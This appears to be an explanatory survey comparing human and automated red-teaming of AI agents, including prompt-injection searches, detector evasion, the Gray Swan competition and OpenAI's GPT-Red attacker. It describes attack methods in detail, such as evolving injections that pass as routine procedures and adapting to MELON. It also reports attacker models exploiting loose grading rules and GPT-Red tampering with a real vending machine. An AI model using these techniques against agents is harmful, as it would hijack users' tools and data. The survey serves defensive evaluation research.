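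Dawson and colleagues report that the models were over 5,000 times as fast as people on hard challenges. This figure compares minutes of computation with average human times of hundreds or thousands of hours, which apparently include all the nights and weekends between a user's first attempt and the solution. The median typed solve in the Crucible study took 1.5 minutes, about as long as the models needed for easy challenges. People also solved several challenges that no model solved, including a second knowledge-extraction task on which 102 of 478 users succeeded. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

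A year later, Dreadnode had built an agent to organise the attacks as well. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe it in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt. It then writes and runs the script, scores the replies and prepares a report. The operator can ask for a different method without writing any code.

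In a test on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours. It used three existing methods, including Crescendo, to pursue 68 harmful goals. The operator only described the goals and reviewed the results.

The paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, overstates what the test measured. Nobody timed a person doing the same job with older tools, so the "weeks" are an estimate. The researchers also say that a full assessment with more methods and goals would take days. The three hours do not include the work people had already done to write the attack methods that the agent combined.

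The reported success rate of 85% is also too high. It counts 573 of the 674 attacks as successes, but the paper classifies only 401 replies as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, so at least 152 of the counted successes must have been refusals. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of the attacks, and there was one for every 19 trials. That is close to the 17 attempts per hand-typed solve on Crucible, but the tasks were too different for a meaningful comparison.

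Even with these corrections, a user who cannot program can now run thousands of trials in an afternoon, which would have required a script on Crucible in 2024. The volume of trials still makes the attacks conspicuous. The agent averaged 43 trials a minute, fast enough to be classified as automated under Crucible's rules if the trials had come in one session.

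## Five hundred contestants and a search algorithm against the same defences

On Crucible, the users who wrote scripts may simply have been better or more determined attackers than those who typed by hand. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and a program the same 29 scenarios. About 500 contestants together broke all 29, while the program, a search algorithm driven by a language model, broke 20. But only one of the three people who tried every scenario did better than the program. These results apply to the attackers of 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers on similar scenarios.

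### Twelve defences

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations used the 29 scenarios as part of a larger test of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but those evaluations used fixed lists of attacks or weak searches that weren't designed to target the defence.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How they work |
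|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it, or add protective wording |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model to break off harmful answers or to ignore instructions found in data |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to classify text as safe or unsafe |
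| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about |

The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, and success rates rose above 90% against most of the 12. For example, a standard fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, while the search succeeded 96% of the time.

MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a neutral request for a summary in the second run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, such as sending an email, MELON attributes the call to the document and flags it. Without a description of MELON, the search still succeeded 76% of the time, because it found some texts that happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers supplied a description, the search adapted by writing texts with a separate, harmless instruction for summary requests, and its success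 rate rose to 95%.

To attack Circuit Breakers, the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning. The model had five tries per session, received the target's reply and a score after each, and succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Circuit Breakers is the method behind RR, which had withstood nearly all automated attacks at their default settings in Scale AI's 2024 test. That test used different rules and judges.

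The 12 defences exclude designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because an injection can't change such a plan and would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, so they make the agent less useful.

### How the search works

The 29 scenarios come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars, files, chat messages and travel bookings. Each scenario combines a user's request, an action the attacker wants, a model and a defence. AgentDojo automatically checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted.

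The search repeats four steps:

1. A controller picks some earlier attempts from a database, including both successful and random ones.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads these attempts with their scores and writes eight new versions.
3. The agent processes each version with the defence switched on.
4. A critic model scores each outcome from 1 to 10, and the score goes into the database together with the agent's replies and tool calls.

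With a limit of 800 queries, this allows about 100 rounds. The graded score is important because most early attempts fail. With only a pass-or-fail result, the search could not rank two failed attempts by how close they came to working, and would have to choose between them at random.

To preserve variety, the database also sorts attempts by length and by how much they differ from others, and keeps only the best in each category. A short, promising attempt therefore survives even if longer ones score higher. The researchers doubt that the exact choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

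The researchers hand-edited the program's standing instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a language model had drafted. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the wider set of attacks on the 12 defences for often relying on human involvement, which makes them hard to reproduce or scale.

Rewriting whole sentences also seems to work better for prompt injection than changing single tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares GCG with TAP, the branching version of PAIR, on 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user task and an attacker's goal. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 24%. TAP took about 0.6 hours per run when it targeted a single pair, compared with 1.5 for GCG. In a smaller test, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using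 GCG's gradients.

This reverses the ranking that Boreiko and colleagues found for jailbreaks, where GCG did better than PAIR. The attacker model may partly explain the difference, since Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 and Boreiko and colleagues used the much weaker Mixtral. At least for prompt injection, automated attacks can now be readable without succeeding less often.

### Prizes and scoring

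The contest had 40 challenges. Contestants typed an injection into a web page, submitted it, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

A successful injection scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in it. The seven highest scorers received $8,000, $3,500, $1,500, $600, $400, $350 and $250, or $14,600 in total. The shortest successful injection on each challenge also won $200, and a contestant could take this prize from another by finding a shorter one. (If all 40 challenges had paid out, the total would have been $22,600, but the researchers give it as $20,000.)

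The prizes came to about $500 per challenge, but the cost of the contestants' work is unknown because nobody recorded their hours. If 500 people had spent two hours each at $20 an hour, their time would have been worth $20,000, the same as the total prizes. At ten hours each, it would have been worth $100,000.

The researchers don't report the cost of the search either. If each call to Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 30 cents and each run of the agent and the critic cost 3 cents, a full search of 100 calls and 800 runs would cost $54. The prize money for one challenge would pay for nine searches.

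An injection of 100 tokens earned 4,900 points and one of 50 tokens earned 4,950, so breaking another challenge was worth far more than shortening an old injection. But the $200 prizes rewarded shortening, so contestants who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. Many of these shorter versions presumably failed, which lowers the success rate per submission without showing that the challenge was hard.

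Contestants also had a harder task than the search algorithm. During the contest, an injection counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's action and also finished the user's task, whereas the search only had to trigger the attacker's action. Nasr and colleagues applied the same criterion to both when they counted the results, but by then contestants had spent time improving injections that would have counted as successes for the search.

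### Pooled and individual success

The table shows the results for the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attacked.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 29 (100%) |
| Best person who tried all 29 | about 22 (75%) |
| Search, one run of up to 800 queries | 20 (69%) |
| The two other people who tried all 29 | fewer than 20 each |

(The percentages are the researchers' figures. No whole number out of 29 gives exactly 75%, and 22 is the closest.)

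In the pooled figure, a scenario counts as broken if any contestant succeeded. If 300 people each had an independent 1.5% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them did. The group could therefore get a perfect score even if most of its members were poor attackers.

The search had only one run per scenario. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The true improvement would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues expect several runs to help considerably. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so four fresh starts of 200 queries might have worked better than one run of 800.

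Hofer and colleagues measured the effect of restarts on GPT-5. They ran TAP four times, each time training it to write one injection for many tasks, and tried each resulting injection six times on every task pair. The average success rate was 4.7%, but at least one try succeeded on 30% of the pairs. That is many more pairs than a single try would have broken, but far fewer than the 68% expected if each of the 24 tries had an independent 4.7% chance of success on every pair.

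Pooling also makes people appear to need fewer queries. The researchers report that contestants needed fewer queries than the search, and that the best used as few as 50. This appears to count only the successful person's own queries. If 300 people make 50 queries each, the agent has received 15,000.

Comparing individuals avoids these problems, but it leaves only three people. They were probably unusually committed, since most contestants didn't try every scenario. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios, a difference that chance could easily produce. The scenarios also overlap, because the contest used one user task and one attacker's goal for each defence and repeated them on several models. A trick that worked on one model could therefore work on the next.

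Unequal effort complicates the comparison further. The search could make up to 800 queries on every scenario, whereas a person could spend an evening on one and five minutes on another. Nasr and colleagues say they would trust the result more if each person had made the same number of attempts on every scenario. The two sides also had different information. When attacking a detector, the search received the detector's confidence score after each try, while contestants weren't told that a detector existed.

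The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. The researchers list the rates for six models with and without each of five defences. In 17 of these 30 pairings, submissions succeeded more often with the defence on. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task, for example, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector that blocks text can hardly make an agent easier to trick, so different contestants, more practice or repeated use of a working injection must explain most increases like this.

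A company that puts an agent on the open internet faces many attackers at once and needs to know whether any of them could succeed. The contest was the better test of this, because the contestants' pooled attacks exposed weaknesses in nine scenarios that the search had missed. The individual results are more relevant to whether a person writes better injections than a program, and they show no clear winner.

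### What the detectors stop and what they cost

Four of the 12 defences are detectors that scan incoming text before the agent acts on it. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial service from Google, which has not published its design.

The table shows how they performed with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a hand-written template that comes with AgentDojo and is worded as an important instruction.

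| Detector | Ordinary user tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

(The medians leave out scenarios where the search failed. The attack results for Protect AI leave out goals that involved stealing a secret which the detector mistook for an attack and removed.)

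PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Protect AI reduced ordinary task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks. PromptGuard barely harmed ordinary use but gave almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep even its partial success if its owner tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

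A single false alarm from a detector can ruin a task. To answer a question about a meeting, an agent may have to read a calendar entry, two emails and a file. If the detector wrongly removes any of them, the answer may be wrong or missing. If each of the four texts has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the agent will lose at least one of them 34% of the time.

Contestants also broke all four detectors, with hundreds of successful injections. The search had access to the detector's score, which a real attacker might not have. However, an attacker can download the three open detectors and test injections on their own computer, so keeping the score secret would mainly protect Model Armor.

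Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker in 2026. In their AutoDojo test, a language model rewrites an injection for only six rounds and is told only how often each version worked. The injection also has to work for many different user requests, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search could tailor its text to a single request. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more resistant, PIGuard reduced the success rate to 4.6%. The detectors thus offer real protection against an attacker limited to a few rounds, but both again reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, by between a quarter and a half.

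### Classifying meaning instead of measuring perplexity

A perplexity filter passes a clearly worded instruction to forward someone's email, because the wording is ordinary. A trained detector instead estimates how likely it is that a text is an attack. In terms of odds,

P(attack | text) / P(harmless | text) = [P(text | attack) / P(text | harmless)] × [P(attack) / P(harmless)]

Perplexity measures only how probable a text is among harmless writing. A detector is also trained on examples of attacks, so it can flag a fluent sentence that attackers use much more often than other people do. In principle, this removes the main weakness of perplexity filters.

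Detectors often learn to recognise the words attackers use rather than the purpose of the text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, used a language model to help write 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The open detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of these correctly. Protect AI's detector, for example, flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

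Li and Liu then built the detector now called PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections, then tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single word can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing such tokens and added them to the training data. The detector's accuracy, averaged across ordinary harmless texts, harmless texts with suspicious words, and attacks, rose to 83%, well above that of earlier open detectors. But when PIGuard screened AgentDojo's emails and files, the number of tasks the agent completed still fell by nearly half, so accuracy on short test sentences is a poor guide to how much the detector disrupts an agent's work.

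Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, isolated the effect of individual words. Protect AI flagged 53.9% of 113 harmless texts that each contained three suspicious words, but only 23.8% after the researchers removed those words. For a newer version of PromptGuard, the rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. On about 4,000 more typical harmless texts, Protect AI flagged 13.8% and the newer PromptGuard flagged 7.4%. At those rates, they would raise 138,000 and 74,000 false alarms per million harmless texts, compared with about 1,000 for Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter.

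A detector that relied less on single words would still have trouble detecting the injections that the search generated, because many of them resemble notes that real companies send. They are worded like a company procedure or an organiser's note, and present the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task without asking the agent to disregard anything.

Suppose a million calendar entries include 100 injections, and half of these contain a request to notify somebody before sharing a guest list. If one in 1,000 harmless entries contains a similar request, a detector that flags such requests will catch 50 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Analysing the text more closely would not solve this, because the harmless and malicious entries could be identical word for word. They differ in who wrote them and in whether the user would want the agent to act on them, and a detector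 cannot determine either from the text alone.

Ma and colleagues found that the problem is worst when the user leaves the decision to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. A false entry on such a list doesn't need to look like a command. With PIGuard defending GPT-4o mini, Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded on 54.2% of tasks that left the decision to a document, compared with 17.3% of tasks where the user specified exactly what to do.

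Better models may push attackers further in this direction. Hofer and colleagues found that crude claims of authority, such as a fake system override, often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored them, and the injections that succeeded against it fitted in with the user's task. When a model resists crude commands, the detector therefore has to deal mainly with attacks that resemble legitimate work.

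Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results support this for PIGuard, which reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, and partly for Protect AI, which halved it. PromptGuard and Model Armor reduced the rate by only four and two percentage points, respectively.

Other defences restrict what the agent may do, so they don't have to recognise an attack from its wording. Progent limits the agent's tool calls to those that the user's request seems to need, and ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, came from the user. In Ma and colleagues' main tests, attacks succeeded against either defence at most 11% of the time, even on tasks where the user let a document determine the action. Each defence lowered the completion rate on ordinary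 tasks by at most seven percentage points.

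## GPT-Red and human attackers on the same prompt-injection scenarios

The search algorithm in the 29-scenario contest used a general-purpose language model to write its attacks, whereas GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, was trained specifically to attack other models. On scenarios from a later and larger competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% and people on 13%. The 13% is almost certainly an average over single human attacks, because for every model the contestants together broke at least 35% of the scenarios they faced. GPT-Red is clearly a better attacker than the model it was trained from, but the comparison with people probably overstates its lead over them.

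### A competition with 464 participants

The human attacks come from a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and the prizes totalled $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

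The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They wrote text for one fixed place, such as an email or a comment in a file, and the attack succeeded only if the agent took that action within a single turn.

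In most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored its final reply on up to three criteria, such as whether the reply revealed the injection. With the more resistant models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the action also passed the check on the reply.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) |
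|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios that at least one person broke | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

(Four of the 41 scenarios belonged to a pilot round and do not count here.)

Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded. In the per-attempt success rates, every unsubmitted attempt counts as a failure, even if the attack worked.

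The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks when the competition ended. But the 50 most active people did about 88% of the work. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all presenting the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A count of successful attacks can therefore greatly overstate the number of ideas behind them.

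### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents learn at the same time. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a model to act as defender, a place for the attack (usually the result of one tool call) and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
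2. GPT-Red reads the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and submits one final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack keeps to the rules. If it doesn't, GPT-Red gets no reward.
4. The defender reads the final version and carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
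6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

The defenders' reward depends on finishing the task because a model could otherwise become safe by refusing to do anything. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeds less often until it finds another. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks appeared later.

Step 2 resembles what a person does in a competition, except that GPT-Red can also write programs. In one case, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and finding out which group contained the PIN. With ten groups per round, four rounds would be enough for all 10,000 possibilities.

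Step 3 includes these checks because an attacker rewarded only for success will cheat. A real attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetched it, so an attack that rewrites the tool's behaviour does not show that a real attack would work. Models related to GPT-Red also exploited badly worded rules. For example, if a developer's instructions banned unusual symbols, an attacker model could ask for an answer in Chinese and the grading program would record a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common in tasks where the attacker writes a chat message. Some automated successes may therefore be grading faults that a person reading the results would probably not count.

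Training against a single defender often produced an attacker that used only one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no one kind of attack worked on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

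Variety matters because the attacks become training material. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack. Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's attacks to be very diverse after reading examples, but they report no measurement of diversity.

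### What the 84% and the 13% count

In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found "success on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans". Their paper calls the same quantity the average attack success rate. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives a formula for the human figure, but the competition's results rule out two obvious interpretations.

It cannot be the share of attempts on GPT-5.1 that succeeded, because that share was at most 8.5% for every model. Nor can it be the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. The lowest such share for any model was the 35% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds, but even there people broke at least 13 scenarios. (The organisers' stored collection has 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario.)

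The figure could be the share of submissions that succeeded, which was 12.8% across all the models. But GPT-5.1 was harder to attack than most of them, so the match may be a coincidence.

The other reading, that 13% is the share of stored human attacks that work on GPT-5.1, fits the paper better. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on every model. Wallace and colleagues describe taking scenarios with human-written attacks, removing each attack and having a model write a new one. A rate of 13% is plausible for the stored attacks, which succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But only 4% of them came from attempts on GPT-5.1. If this reading is right, most of the people in the comparison had been writing for a different model, whereas the announcement describes them as attacking GPT-5.1.

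On either reading, the 13% describes how often one human attack works. GPT-5.5's average success was about the same as the people's when it had to write a single attack without testing it, which supports this. A person who made several attempts at a scenario would do better. If each attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 13 attacks would break a scenario 84% of the time, though in practice unequal difficulty would raise the number of attacks needed.

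The two sides also received different feedback. Contestants saw the agent's response to each attempt and, after a submission, the judges' scores. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.1 repeatedly before submitting its final attack. In training, the tool it used for these queries often also returned the target's token probabilities and judge models' assessments. An attacker can use such details, like the graded scores in the 29-scenario test, to tell when a failed attack came close.

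The human attackers may also have had a harder task because they had to hide their attacks from the user. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition, and Wallace and colleagues do not specify whether the same rule applied there.

The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is much better controlled, since both could query the same target. GPT-5.5 did considerably better with queries than without, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. On ten other tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two made similar progress at first. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept succeeding at them.

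Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. The test could not have shown this ability, since other people had already chosen the attack's goal and where to place it. In a real system, finding a document that an outsider can edit and an agent will read may take most of the effort.

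New attack ideas are also hard to credit to either humans or GPT-Red alone. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning so that the target continues from it. Wallace and colleagues consider this an independent discovery, and note that other researchers made it at about the same time. Contestants were also using the idea, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the competition, at 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts.

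### The cost of a trained attacker

The competition's prizes came to 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per success. At 15 cents per attempt, a success cost about $1.70 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and $29 on Claude Opus 4.5. The contestants' time was worth more than the prizes. If an attempt took two minutes, they worked about 9,000 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $181,000, or $21 per success.

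Unlike human attackers, GPT-Red has a high upfront cost and a low cost per success. Its training used roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but they do not give its price. If it cost $10 million and each success afterwards cost $1, GPT-Red would break even with human attackers, who cost $21 per success, after 500,000 successes, nearly 60 times as many as the whole competition produced.

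A developer who trains models on attacks may well need that many. Wallace and colleagues argue that human red-teaming yields valuable examples, but not in the volume and variety that training requires. Training the attacker is also a recurring expense. OpenAI trained a series of earlier attackers over about six months, each with more computation than the last, and plans to continue as its models improve.

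A run of this size would make no sense for an attacker targeting one company's agent, and outsiders cannot use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it private. They can use an ordinary model instead. GPT-5.5 with query access exceeded the human average without special training, for the price of its tokens.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained an attacker by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor. They wanted the attacker to pursue any goal a user described in ordinary language, including goals for which nobody had yet built an automatic test.

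A much larger model wrote examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme for a judge model, which produced 36,220 training prompts. The reward was lowest for an output from which no attack could be extracted, slightly higher for a properly formatted attack that failed, and highest for a successful attack. The middle level teaches the model being trained the format before it has learned to succeed.

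Padmakumar and colleagues tested their trained attacker on goals absent from its training, and judged success with detectors it had never encountered. It still did better than the original Qwen3-8B, so it had learned more than how to score well on one detector. They compared it only with the untrained model, so the result shows that a small attacker can improve, but not that it has reached a human contestant's level. Unlike GPT-Red, their attacker writes each attack without first querying the target and seeing its reply.

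### Why stored attacks stop being informative

OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly to train its next model. GPT-5.6 practised resisting GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues then tested it in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks it failed to resist |
|---|---|
| Stored human attacks from the competition | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios | under 4% of attempts |
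| GPT-Red's direct injections, typed into the chat | 0.05% |
| Strong attacks, data sets and subject areas held back from training | 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the set |

(One of the human attacks appeared to succeed, but a person who checked it found a grading error.)

The zero in the first row covers only stored attacks, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 was immune. If OpenAI replayed all 2,679 of them, attacks like these probably succeed less than about 0.1% of the time. GPT-Red's new attacks on the same scenarios could still succeed up to 4% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker would need 17 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

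Stored attacks lose their value partly because most of them were never strong. The collection holds up to nine attacks for each model and scenario, so the models that were easiest to break account for the most attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 344 and Claude Opus 4.5 for only 44. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks and found that the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly the whole collection is therefore too weak to test a new model at least as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5, and the attack success rate will be close to zero even without further work by the model's developer.

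Developers also use old attacks to improve their models, and Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models for this purpose. Once a model has been trained to recognise a trick, replaying the trick measures only whether the training worked. A live attacker, whether a person or a program, would notice the failure and try something else. Two new models may therefore both resist every attack in the collection but differ greatly in how well they resist a live attacker.

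Most models in the competition answered without reasoning first, whereas OpenAI tested its models with a high level of reasoning. This probably gave GPT-5.6 some protection against attacks that people had tuned on models that weren't reasoning. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the collection on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

The last row of the table shows that a stored set of attacks can still be hard if it is recent and well chosen. For part of that test, OpenAI measured how often GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. Some of the failures in that row may come from ambiguous cases or grading mistakes, which Wallace and colleagues warn sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

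The figure of under 4% may also make GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is. GPT-5.6 had already been trained against GPT-Red's typical attacks, while GPT-Red had no training against GPT-5.6. An equally strong attacker that used different methods might succeed more often. On the other hand, the test left out the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds to its products, which would stop some attacks.

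### Plausible text and perplexity filters

Some of GPT-Red's training rules concern how an attack reads. In the jailbreak tasks, an attack earns no reward unless it resembles a plausible conversation with a user. In the injection tasks, the checks sometimes require the text to match the format of the tool result it replaces, or to stay within a length limit.

Where a plausibility rule applies, GPT-Red learns to write fluent attacks during training, so it doesn't need the added penalty or limit that got GCG's suffixes past a perplexity filter. It also needs no information about any particular filter. A filter that looks for GCG-like suffixes would probably catch very few of its attacks.

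No measurements have confirmed this. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Dziemian and colleagues report the perplexity of any attack, and the competition's organisers asked companies to switch off their filters. Plausible text can also be hard to predict. Many of GPT-Red's published examples contain file names, web addresses, code or imitation system messages, which a filter tuned on ordinary prose might flag.

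Real tool results often contain high-perplexity strings too. Suppose an ordinary search result contains a long web address whose middle eight tokens have a perplexity of 5,000. A filter has to allow that perplexity if the agent is to read search results, so it will also pass an injection that contains a similar address. Matching the expected format helps an attacker avoid detection here, just as matching ordinary prose does elsewhere.

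The human-written attacks may have looked stranger than GPT-Red's. A language model that labelled the human attempts by strategy found encoded or hidden text in about 9% of them, including instructions in invisible characters. Such text would probably have high perplexity. About 30% of the attempts imitated the formatting of a system prompt. Contestants had no reason to avoid odd-looking text, because the organisers judged only what the agent did and what it told the user.

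GPT-Red can also avoid the many failed attempts that made scripts conspicuous on Crucible by practising on a simulation of its target. OpenAI let it attack a vending machine in an OpenAI office, where a language model sets the prices and orders stock. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red sent its attack to the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The operator would have had no record of the practice attempts. An attacker needs to know enough about the system to build a good copy, and OpenAI gave GPT-Red both a description and the simulation.

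### Human and automated tests since July 2026

Developers now publish results from both kinds of attack in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These results depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which very strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached up to 92%.

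If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100, so these scenarios probably differed in difficulty too. The same model's 0.5% rate in the competition does not contradict the 4.7%, because it covers all the contestants' attempts, including the bad ones.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true success rate could still be a little over 2%. As with GPT-5.6, the result also depends on how strong and recent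 the attacks were.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model yet on the external prompt-injection benchmark. It covers outside red-teaming separately from tests of coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic's card from the end of June also included a live bug bounty, which pays people for attacks that work on the current model. A bounty doesn't go out of date, because its attackers can respond to the developer's latest fixes.

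Gray Swan tries to make its stored attacks stay useful for longer by keeping them secret. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, draws its attacks from public competitions and withholds the test items so that they don't end up in training data. The company still needs new attacks and continues to pay people to write them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest, which opened in October for attacks on AI agents, offers $300,000 in prizes, over seven times as much as the competition that supplied GPT-Red's scenarios.
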